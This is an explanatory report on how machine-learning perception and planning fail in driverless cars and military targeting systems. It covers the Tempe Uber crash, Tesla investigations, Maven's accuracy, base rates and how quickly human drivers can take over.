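# AI in vehicles and weapons: how it fails, how its safety is assured, and the problem of opaque decisions

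## What AI changes in a safety-critical system

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people. Engineers have run software in such systems for decades, including railway signals, aircraft flight controls and radiotherapy machines. Since the 2010s, carmakers and armed forces have added machine-learning programs, which acquire much of their behaviour from data. These programs do work that used to need a person's eyes, such as spotting a cyclist at a junction or picking out a tank in satellite imagery. Cars with such software now carry paying passengers without a driver, and armies use it to steer drones and draw up lists of possible targets.

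Safety engineers organise their work around hazards. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as a car moving towards a person it has not detected. Engineers can work to prevent that state, but they cannot control whether the person steps back in time. Assurance is the work of producing justified confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It often results in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough in stated conditions. These terms are harder to apply to weapons, because a weapon is meant to cause harm. For weapons, the relevant failures are attacks on people or objects that the users did not mean to attack or had no right to attack.

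### Written rules and learned behaviour

A metro train might have a requirement that its doors stay locked while it moves faster than 3 km/h. A designer assigns that requirement to the door controller, a programmer writes a line of code that compares the measured speed with the limit, and a tester tries speeds just below and just above it. A table links the requirement, the line and the test. Software of this kind still fails, quite often because somebody wrote the wrong requirement. But an investigator can trace the failure from an open door back to a line of code, or to a requirement that nobody wrote.

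"Detect pedestrians" does not break down like that. A pedestrian may be pushing a bicycle, sitting in a wheelchair, wearing a carnival costume or standing three-quarters hidden behind a van, and no list of rules about shapes and colours covers them all. So developers build a learned component, a part of the system whose behaviour comes from training on data and not from written rules. They collect images, have people mark the pedestrians, and run a procedure that adjusts the component's internal numbers, its weights, until the output mostly matches the marks. In symbols, the procedure looks for weights w that make this average small:

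(1/N) × Σ L(f_w(x_i), y_i)

Here x_i is one of N training images, y_i is the human marking for it, f_w(x_i) is the component's output, and L is a penalty that grows with the mismatch between the output and the marking. A modern detector has millions of weights, and no engineer sets them by hand.

The training examples now define the requirement, and the average error over them can be low even when the component does badly on some rare kind of pedestrian, because rare cases barely affect the average. The average also covers only the images in the collection, so it does not measure the effect of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in the training data and those the component meets in use (a first snowfall, or a new type of scooter). To fix a fault in the door controller, a programmer can correct one line without changing the rest, but a developer who retrains a detector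 on more wheelchairs alters weights that also affect how it handles everything else, and has to test everything again.

McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues argue in *The Safety of Autonomy* that existing safety processes still apply to autonomous systems but need added methods, especially where machine learning handles perception and decisions. The traceability table still works for the parts that people wrote, but confidence in the learned parts has to come from evidence about the data, the training and the behaviour in tests.

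### One decision in a driverless car

Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 50 km/h, about 14 metres per second, when a woman steps out between two parked vans.

In the first stage, sensing, cameras record images, radar measures distance and speed with radio waves, and lidar measures distance with laser pulses. This stage relies mostly on physics and conventional signal processing. Machine learning becomes central in the next stage, detection, where a trained network turns the measurements into a list of objects, each with a position, a label such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score. A developer has to choose a score below which the software ignores an object. If that threshold is too high, the car may drive on towards the woman, but if it is too low, the car will brake for steam and plastic bags and may be hit from behind.

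Prediction, which is also usually learned, estimates where each object will go over the next few seconds, often as several possible paths with a probability for each. Planning then compares paths the car could take and picks the one that scores best on collision risk, traffic law and comfort. Developers traditionally wrote this scoring by hand, but more of it is now learned. Control turns the chosen path into steering and brake commands, generally with methods older than modern machine learning.

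The whole sequence repeats many times a second, and any delay means the car travels farther before it stops. Braking hard on a dry road, at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs 13.9² / (2 × 7), or about 14 metres, to stop. If the detector registers the woman half a second late, the car covers another 7 metres before the brakes come on.

A written rule late in the chain cannot correct an error made by a learned component earlier on. For example, a traceable rule in the planner never to steer towards a pedestrian has no effect if the detector missed the pedestrian. Partly for this reason, engineers add runtime monitors, which are separate, simpler components that watch a system in operation and restrict or override it. A monitor might, for instance, brake whenever lidar returns show something solid in the path.

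The division between written and learned parts is also changing. In its third-quarter results, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), the Chinese operator Pony AI describes software that learns basic driving skills in pre-training and then practises in simulation by reinforcement learning, which adjusts behaviour according to results. The company argues that only this second step can take the software past the limits of human driving data and deal with rare dangerous situations, though this is a claim to investors rather than a measured result. Tesla and the British company Wayve have gone further by training single networks that turn camera images into a driving path. This design can remove the intermediate list of objects that an inspector might have checked.

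### Levels of automation and the operational design domain

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels. At Level 0 a person drives, sometimes with the help of warnings or emergency braking. At Level 1 software handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both, but at both levels the driver must supervise throughout. At Level 3 the software does the whole driving task in stated conditions, and a person must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 vehicle doesn't need that person, because when it cannot continue safely it performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as stopping or pulling over. Level 5 would be Level 4 without limits on where and when the vehicle can drive itself, and nobody offers it.

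The levels describe who has to watch the road, but people often misread them as grades of quality. A Level 4 shuttle that drives slowly around one campus may be a much simpler machine than a Level 2 car on a motorway. Driverless taxis are Level 4, but their operators still employ remote assistants, who respond to queries from the vehicles or suggest a path.

A vehicle's operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which its developer intends it to drive itself. This domain can shrink suddenly, as it did when California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless taxis from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026 (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Three Waymo cars had driven into a construction zone on 5 November, and a day later another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles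 that were holding back traffic. The department said that the cars' repeatedly entering work zones was an imminent hazard. Waymo said the construction-zone encounters had caused no injuries or collisions, but it suspended paid freeway rides in every market where it offered them.

The cars had trouble with construction zones, not with freeways as such. But construction zones come and go, and an operator can keep its cars off a type of road far more easily than it can keep them away from a condition they must first recognise.

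### One decision in a targeting process

A military staff choosing what to strike follows a longer series of steps, with people involved at several of them. Collection provides drone video, satellite images, intercepted communications and reports from the ground. Identification turns this material into claims, such as that a building is a command post or a vehicle is a rocket launcher. Nomination adds a possible target to a list, with the reasons for attacking it. In review, analysts, officers and often lawyers check the identification, estimate the harm to civilians and compare the plan with the law of armed conflict. A commander then orders the strike, and someone assesses the result.

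AI is used mostly at identification, where detectors similar to the car's search images for equipment, and at nomination, where software matches sources and ranks candidates. Software that finds, ranks or recommends targets while a human decides whether to strike is called a decision-support system. Outlook India, a news magazine, relays the Israeli military's account of its own practice, in which data-processing tools help analysts cross-reference information, but human analysts identify the targets, authorised officers approve them and commanders decide whether to strike. The account makes clear who makes each decision, but not how long each person spends reviewing a target or what they would need to see to reject it. These details matter because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

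The two chains fail on different timescales. In the car, a detection error can become a collision within a second, too quickly for a passenger to step in. In targeting, there may be hours or days in which to catch an error, but in that time a correct identification can also become outdated because the launcher has driven off or a family has moved in.

The International Committee of the Red Cross defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects and applies force to targets without further human intervention. It typically does this by comparing sensor readings, such as heat, shape or speed, with a stored target profile. A remotely piloted drone is not autonomous in this sense, because a person flies it and decides when to fire, even if software steadies the flight or highlights objects on the screen. Outlook India points out that the same is true of a drone that navigates by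 camera when jamming cuts the satellite signal, so long as an operator still chooses and approves the target. An autonomous weapon does not need machine learning. Since the 1980s, warships have carried guns that can fire on incoming missiles using radar and written rules. Military writers also describe humans as "in", "on" or "out of" the loop, but states have not agreed on these as legal categories.

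The human's role in a system determines how much damage an opaque error can do. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) describes a learned detector that flags an unarmed man as a threat, for reasons its users could not have foreseen. If the detector only advises, a guard looks at the video, sees no weapon and does nothing. If the detector is part of an autonomous weapon, the same mistake can lead to an attack, possibly beyond radio range, where nobody can call it off. The guard in this example has time and a clear picture, however, and an advisory system whose user has neither starts to resemble the autonomous one.

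### Three sources of opacity

A system is opaque when people cannot tell how or why it reached a decision. ("Decision" is shorthand here. Wood and Rebera hold that machines only execute processes and do not really decide anything.) In 2016 the researcher Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity, which call for different remedies.

Secrecy is the simplest form of opacity. A company keeps its model and driving logs as trade secrets, or a military classifies its software and the intelligence that feeds it. The secret system may be a simple rule that anyone could understand. No explanation method helps, because the owner refuses to reveal the system. Only disclosure, whether voluntary or legally required, removes this form of opacity.

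A system can also be opaque because the observer lacks expertise. A crash victim's family, a judge or an infantry officer may not understand material that an engineer finds clear. Training helps, and so would a better explanation method, if it suits the person and the task. An officer deciding whether to launch needs to know the conditions in which the detector makes mistakes, and an account of its internal arithmetic would not help her much.

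The last source of opacity is the scale and learned nature of the model itself, which make it hard for even engineers to understand. Wood and Rebera distinguish two kinds of opacity. Some systems are opaque in practice because a competent person could follow any single connection but not all of them together, and because developers may retrain the model within weeks, before anyone has finished reviewing it. Systems can also be opaque in principle, for example because their layers have no meaning that humans can fully identify. Wood and Rebera place virtually all systems trained on large datasets in both groups, but exempt rule-based AI and some small learned models. "In principle" seems too strong for some of their reasons, such as mathematics that nobody has yet worked out, because these describe the current state of research, which may change.

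Explanation methods mainly target this last kind of opacity, and a better method could remove some of it if its explanations were faithful. A faithful explanation identifies what actually produced the decision, not just a plausible reason for it. An unfaithful one can make matters worse, because a reader with little expertise will find it clear and trust it without grounds. Even if Waymo's engineers had a perfect method, the public would learn nothing from it unless the company shared the results.

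### How far deployment has gone by late 2026

Waymo runs the leading driverless taxi service in the United States. Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* puts its fleet at roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026. It also cites a Semafor report, based on unnamed people familiar with the plans, that Waymo aims to have 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027. Earlier in 2026, Waymo reported more than 500,000 paid rides a week, up from about 50,000 in May 2024, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. The California figures are firmer because they come from the state's utilities regulator. Hubbard's *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026) counts 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September, or about 357,000 a week. Waymo's cars drive nearly half their miles without a passenger, so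 ride counts understate how much other road users encounter them.

Chinese companies operate on a similar scale. Pony AI had 2,768 driverless taxis on 30 September and aims for 3,500 by the end of the year. Its rival WeRide had more than 1,800 vehicles in 13 countries on 31 July, as Huxiu's *小马智行* (2026) reports. For Apollo Go, the search company Baidu's service, the available figures are for distance. 杨 (2026), in *百度Q3财报*, gives about 34 million kilometres in the third quarter and more than 390 million in total by the end of October. Waymo, Pony AI and WeRide together have roughly 8,500 vehicles, though the counts are from different dates and may use different methods.

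No comparable count exists for weapons. Drones account for an estimated 70 per cent of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, but that figure includes drones that a pilot steers all the way to the target by video link. In June 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry described a new generation of interceptor drones that do much of the work themselves after an operator selects the incoming aircraft and orders the engagement, Outlook India reports. A New York Times investigation concluded that a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July had used AI to select its specific target.

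The best-known American decision-support system is Maven. It began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to search drone video with computer vision. It has since grown into the Maven Smart System, a product of the software company Palantir that combines data from many sources on one screen and helps users find and nominate targets. NATO bought a version in 2025.

Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, to be led by a four-star officer and given powers like those of a military service. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Military Times, 2026) reports that the command is meant to spread autonomous and robotic systems across the armed forces faster than the present procurement system can. An interim effort, Project Agincourt, is to spend a year preparing for the command by bringing operators, engineers and companies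 together in short development cycles. Hegseth said the military would test the systems in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat, and use the results to decide which to expand. Combat testing is the most consequential part of the plan for safety assurance, because the military would get some of the evidence about a weapon's failures only after its first use on people.

The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a memo dated 30 November sets a deadline of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and a date of 1 October 2027 for initial operating capability. A new command of this type needs authority from Congress, but the project's leaders wrote that the defence secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not pass a law granting it.

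## Errors of perception and prediction

### From sensor data to a labelled object

A driverless car's detector examines each camera image or lidar scan as thousands of overlapping candidate regions. For each region, the network computes a raw score for every label it can assign, plus one for "background". In one common design, a formula called softmax then turns the raw scores z into confidence scores p that add up to 1:

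p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j)

For example, raw scores of 4 for pedestrian, 2 for cyclist and 1 for background give confidence scores of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The software drops regions that score below a threshold and merges those that seem to show the same object. A tracker then links objects in one frame to those in the next and works out their speeds.

A score of 0.84 means an 84 per cent chance that a pedestrian is there only if the detector is calibrated, so that about 84 per cent of the objects it scores near 0.84 really are pedestrians. Developers can check this only on the data they have. The formula also divides all the confidence among labels that the developers chose in advance, so an overturned lorry gets scores that add up to 1 even if no label fits it. The detector scores only the objects it finds, so if it misses a cyclist completely, the planner receives the same input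 as it would for an empty road.

Suppose a developer wants the car to brake whenever the expected harm of driving on is greater than the expected harm of braking. If p is the probability that a person is in the way, M the harm of hitting them and F the harm of braking for nothing, the car should brake when p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M). If hitting a person is 1,000 times worse than a needless stop, the threshold is about 0.1 per cent. A car with that setting would be close to unusable, because a detector running at ten frames a second processes 36,000 frames an hour. Even one false alarm per 10,000 frames would cause three or four needless emergency stops every hour.

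Developers can reduce these stops by making the car wait until several frames agree before it brakes. This filters out brief flickers but not a shadow that stays in view, and at 50 km/h the car travels another 1.4 metres for each tenth of a second it waits. Uber's engineers accepted later braking in return for fewer false alarms in the test cars they were running in 2018.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of those cars killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data. The table below condenses the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle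 Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Speed (km/h) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 | Vehicle (from radar) | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 72 | Other (from lidar, as in all later rows) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 72 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 72 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
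| 2.6 | 72 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 72 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 70 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 70 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's way |
| 0.2 | 65 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's way |

Radar detected the woman when she was about 107 metres away, and the system reported no faults during the trip. But the software never labelled her a pedestrian. Its labels for her kept changing, and because of two design decisions, those changes led to a fatal prediction error.

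The system predicted an object's path from its label, which suggested where such an object would normally go, and from its earlier positions, which showed how it was moving. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. As its label for a woman walking steadily across the road kept changing, the software treated her as a series of new objects, each standing still or travelling along a lane. The software also did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road unless they were near a crosswalk. Yet Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and the company's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. A reviewer could have found both of these design decisions without understanding the inner workings of a neural network.

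At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software finally placed the woman in the car's path and found that it could no longer steer around her. It then withheld braking for one second, a delay that Uber called "action suppression" and had added because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. The system was supposed to check the hazard during that second while the operator took over, but it did not alert the operator. After the delay, Uber's rules allowed maximum braking only if it would prevent the collision altogether. It was too late for that, so the car sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown.

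Braking 1.2 seconds before impact would not have stopped the car in time. At the system's maximum deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, the car needed about 27 metres to stop and had about 22. If it had reached that deceleration immediately, it would have hit the pedestrian at roughly 30 km/h instead of about 63 km/h. But Uber had also limited how quickly deceleration could increase, to 5 metres per second squared each second, so reaching the maximum would have taken 1.4 seconds, longer than the time left.

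The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking was switched off during automated driving. Volvo and Uber considered it incompatible with the automated driving system, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake unit could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. The emergency braking avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 16 km/h in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally.

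That left only the operator to prevent the crash. Her phone account was streaming a television show, and she looked down six seconds before impact and up again about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors.

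The crash involved a prototype from Uber, which has since sold its self-driving division. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, the software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed and treated jaywalking as a possible goal. It also braked without the one-second delay, even when braking could only reduce the force of a crash, and the Volvo system stayed on. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, a version from September 2018 recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the time of impact and avoided the collision. Uber also reported that removing the delay had not increased false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 40 km/h on a one-mile loop, so the result is weak evidence about a car travelling at 72 km/h.

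### Rear-end collisions and false detections

Before the Tempe crash, Uber had recorded 37 crashes and incidents involving its test cars in automated mode. In 25 of them, another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The same pattern appears in later data from other companies, but its cause is open to dispute.

In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, Cummings (2026) sorts California's self-driving car crashes in 2023 into possible false detections (50 per cent), unexpected actions by others (33 per cent), missed detections (10 per cent) and planning mistakes (7 per cent). Cummings argues that designers anticipated only missed detections and planning mistakes. But Uber seems to have anticipated false detections too, since by 2018 it had built in a one-second braking delay to deal with them.

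In Cummings's largest category of crashes, the self-driving car braked hard and another vehicle hit it from behind. She infers that the car braked for obstacles that did not exist, and mentions shadows and low sun as possible causes. She compares the 50 per cent with about 30 per cent for crashes of human-driven cars and finds the difference concerning.

Rear-end crashes can make up a larger share of driverless cars' crashes without being more frequent. For example, human drivers might have 100 crashes, including 30 in which another car hits them from behind. A driverless fleet covering the same distance might also be hit from behind 30 times but have only 30 other crashes instead of 70. Rear-end crashes would then make up half of the fleet's total, even though they were no more frequent and no car had braked for a phantom object. Driverless cars may also brake for real objects that the following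 driver has not noticed, or brake harder than that driver expects.

An investigator would need the sensor logs to separate these cases, because they could show whether the car braked, what it detected and whether anything was there. Phantom braking certainly exists, and Cummings reports class actions against Tesla over it in the United States and Australia. But she labels the category "possible" false detections and then treats it as established. The 50 per cent figure is probably closer to an upper limit than to a best estimate.

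The second category is errors of prediction. Cummings argues that a network can continue familiar patterns but cannot infer what might happen out of view, so the car does not slow down as a cautious driver would. She cites collisions with reversing trucks, poor decisions in turns across oncoming traffic, and the 2023 crash in which a Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. Her claim that computer-vision AI has no memory is too strong, because a tracker stores earlier positions and engineers decide when it deletes them.

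Her examples of missed detections include Waymo cars that drove into poles, gates and flooded roads. Lidar cannot measure the depth of water and can miss long, thin objects. In the planning category, the car senses the scene correctly but chooses a bad path, such as one that leaves a cyclist no room or goes around a stopped school bus. The percentages are also three years old, and Cruise, which ran much of the San Francisco fleet in 2023, has since closed its taxi service.

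### Distribution shift in practice

A confidence threshold that worked in testing can fail when conditions change, because the same score may no longer indicate the same chance of being right. According to Military Times, an experimental US Air Force targeting program in 2021 was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions, while its stated confidence was 90 per cent. Major General Daniel Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. Defense One, which first reported his remarks, said the developers had trained the program on oblique views and it performed badly on views from almost directly overhead. Raising the threshold to 0.8 would probably have helped little, because many of the wrong answers scored above that.

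Cars face a more ordinary kind of shift when sun glare or dust obscures a camera's view. The main US investigation of this problem concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a Level 2 system that relies only on cameras. Tesla began to drop radar in 2021 and then added degradation detection, software meant to recognise when the cameras can't see enough and warn the driver.

In October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal regulator of vehicle safety, opened a preliminary inquiry into crashes involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system in reduced visibility. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and lists nine crashes, in which one person died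 and one was injured. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in each of which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla began work on an update to its degradation detection in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it. According to the agency's notice closing the preliminary stage, Tesla also said on an earnings call in April 2025 that "direct photon-counting" eliminated the loss of performance in glare.

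Nine crashes among millions of cars do not show that FSD is more dangerous than a human driver in glare. The true number may be higher, because Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently. But the alleged defect is that FSD does not show drivers when a camera is blinded, rather than that it crashes often. A supervising driver can compensate only if they know the camera is blinded, and they cannot tell that from the absence of an object on the screen.

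On 2 July, the agency asked Tesla for much of the missing evidence. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks for the maximum distances at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. It also asks which conditions the system cannot recognise, and requests all material related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". The letter excludes conditions the vehicle can clear itself, such as ordinary rain with wipers or darkness with headlights. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extends the deadline to 23 September for eight of Tesla's answers, including those on photon-counting and the radar document.

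The case was still an engineering analysis in October 2026, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). On 13 October a Tesla hit a police car at a freeway closure in Fairfield, California, and its driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was on or that poor visibility played a part. A separate NHTSA investigation into traffic violations with FSD covers 2.9 million Teslas, according to CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers*.

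### Patterns that mislead a classifier

People can also cause errors deliberately by designing inputs. An attacker can keep the model's weights fixed and adjust the image until the penalty L, which training reduces, is large. In a digital image, the attacker can change every pixel slightly, but on a street the changes have to fit on something like a sticker and work from many distances and angles. The attacker therefore searches for a pattern that raises the average penalty over many simulated views.

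In 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. A research classifier labelled it a speed limit sign in about 85 per cent of the frames. They tested the classifier alone, but a self-driving car also has a tracker and often a map.

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025), Ningfei Wang and colleagues tested published attacks on the sign-recognition systems of commercially sold cars. Some attacks succeeded every time against a particular function in a particular car. Most did not work on other systems, and the overall success rate was much lower than earlier academic work had suggested. One reason seems to be that many commercial systems keep a sign in memory once they have recognised it. An attack that hides a sign must therefore prevent recognition throughout the car's approach.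 Creating a false sign is easier, because one brief mistake by the system may be enough.

Sign recognition is only a small part of driving, and these tests do not show how a driverless taxi with lidar and detailed maps would respond. They do suggest that such patterns can work outside the laboratory, and that a sticker that fools one network may not fool every car.

Deception is routine in war and requires no knowledge of the network's weights. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. He considers it effective in large offensives against targets in the open. His estimate comes from experience at the front, not from a controlled test. Camouflage is a form of distribution shift that carmakers rarely face, since the other side creates it on purpose and can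 change it once the software improves.

### Maven's accuracy and the base rate

The most widely quoted figures for military target recognition come from Maven, the Pentagon's decision-support system. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility. Military Times takes these figures from Pentagon data in a 2024 Bloomberg report, so they may not describe the software in use now. They also measure only object recognition, which is one step in targeting. Recognising a building correctly does not show whether its use has changed, and former officials suspect that such a change was missed in the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

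"Correctly identified" is also ambiguous. If the 60 per cent is the share of real tanks that Maven labels as tanks, it does not count the trucks and tractors that Maven mislabels as tanks. A commander who sees an alert needs to know how likely it is to be right, which depends heavily on how rare the target is.

Suppose a detector searches 100,000 objects, of which 100 are missile launchers. It detects 95 per cent of the launchers and raises a false alarm for 1 per cent of everything else. That gives 95 true alerts and 999 false ones (1 per cent of 99,900). Fewer than 9 per cent of the alerts are right, although both error rates sound low. In general, if b is the proportion of objects that are real targets, r the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

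share of alerts that are right = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

If the same detector searches only a suspected launch area with 100 launchers among 1,000 objects, it produces 95 true alerts and 9 false ones, so about 91 per cent of its alerts are right. On a test set in which half the pictures show launchers, 99 per cent are right. A supplier could truthfully report the 99 per cent figure even if more than nine in ten alerts were wrong in the field.

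A second check can help a great deal. If it has the same error rates and its errors are independent, it passes about 90 of the true alerts and 10 of the false ones, so 90 per cent of the remaining alerts are right. Independence is hard to achieve, though. An analyst who looks at the same blurred image may mistake the same fuel tanker for a launcher, and a good decoy may fool both the analyst and the software. A different source, such as radar or a report from the ground, is more likely to catch the error.

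Lowering the detection threshold finds more launchers but also raises more false alarms. A car that brakes for a shadow usually causes a jolt or a dented bumper, but a strike that follows a false alert may kill the people in a fuel tanker or a farm truck. A missed launcher, however, may go on to fire at a city. Whoever sets the threshold has to decide how to weigh these harms against each other, and no engineering test can settle that question.

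## Drivers, safety monitors and remote assistants

A person who notices a detector's mistake in time can prevent a crash. On public roads, three groups of people do this work. Drivers supervise Level 2 systems in their own cars. Safety monitors, employed by the company, sit in its automated cars, ready to take over. Remote assistants work at desks, sometimes in another state, and respond to requests for help from cars with nobody at the wheel. All three groups can do things the software cannot, but only if they are paying attention, understand the situation and have enough time.

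### How long a takeover lasts

Takeover time is the interval between a signal to take control, usually an alarm, and the driver's first braking or steering. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a car covers 150 metres during a five-second takeover. Braking at 7 metres per second squared takes another 30² / (2 × 7), or about 64 metres. The alarm must therefore sound more than 214 metres before an obstacle for the car to stop in time.

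Measured takeover times vary widely. Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies in 2019 and found a mean of about 2.7 seconds, but the means of individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers who were holding a phone or looking at a screen took longer. In 2017 Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked people in a driving simulator to take over when there was no emergency, and the slowest needed more than 25 seconds. Drivers can also start steering before they have full control. In a 2014 simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues, drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

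Takeovers may well be slower on real roads than in experiments, where people know that something is going to happen and usually hear an alarm when it does. If a car's software misses a stopped lorry, no alarm sounds, so the driver has to notice the lorry and realise that the car is not slowing down.

People are also bad at watching for rare events. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more after the first half hour. Better software can make this problem worse. A driver who covers 15,000 km a year with a system that makes a dangerous error every 100 km will correct it about three times a week, and will probably not trust it. If the errors come every 50,000 km, the same driver will go more than three years between them on average, with little reason to keep watching and no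 practice in stepping in.

### Tesla's Autopilot and its drivers

Autopilot, Tesla's older Level 2 system, keeps a set distance from the car ahead and steers within the lane. NHTSA began investigating it after Teslas hit emergency vehicles at the scenes of earlier incidents. NHTSA closed the investigation on 25 April 2024 after reviewing 956 crashes (*Autopilot System Driver Controls*, 2024).

The agency set aside 489 of the 956 crashes, for example because the data were insufficient or another vehicle was at fault. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least brake for. These 211 crashes killed 14 people. In another 145, the car left a wet or otherwise slippery road.

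The other 111 crashes happened after drivers became confused about which functions were on. A firm enough push on the steering wheel switched off the automatic steering but left the cruise control running, so the car kept its speed while nobody steered it. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) examines 55 of these crashes in detail. In 43 of them, the driver had switched off the automatic steering less than five seconds before the crash, apparently without realising it.

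For 109 of the front-end crashes, investigators could work out how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver before impact. The last column of the table converts these times into distances for a car travelling at 30 metres per second, though the actual speeds varied.

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 300 m or more |
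| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 150 to 300 m |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 60 to 150 m |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | Less than 60 m |

A driver who is watching the road and reacts in 1.5 seconds needs about 109 metres to stop from 108 km/h. Such a driver would have had room to stop in 59 of the 109 crashes. A distracted driver who needed five seconds to take over could have travelled 150 metres before braking. Among 135 crashes with usable records of the driver's response, 82 per cent of drivers did not brake at all or braked less than a second before impact. A full second of hard braking would only have slowed a car from 108 to about 83 km/h.

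These drivers had satisfied Tesla's checks on their attention. NHTSA concluded that the checks were too weak for a system that did so much of the driving, and called Tesla an outlier in the industry. Autopilot resisted when a driver tried to adjust the steering and switched off its steering if the driver persisted, whereas other companies' systems paused and then resumed by themselves. The agency argued that Tesla's design could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving, and that the name "Autopilot" encouraged them to trust the system too much.

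The investigation did not establish how often cars crash per kilometre with Autopilot on. Tesla mostly receives automatic data about crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and in 2021 airbags deployed in only 18 per cent of all crashes reported to US police. The agency's main finding rests on repeated cases in which the hazard was plainly visible and the driver did nothing, so it does not depend on a crash rate.

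Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars on 12 December 2023. It acknowledged in its filing that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse, and the remedy was a software update with more effective warnings. On the day NHTSA closed its investigation, it opened a new one into whether the update worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes of updated cars and notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that, in the agency's tests with the camera obscured, the update did not change how the warnings began.

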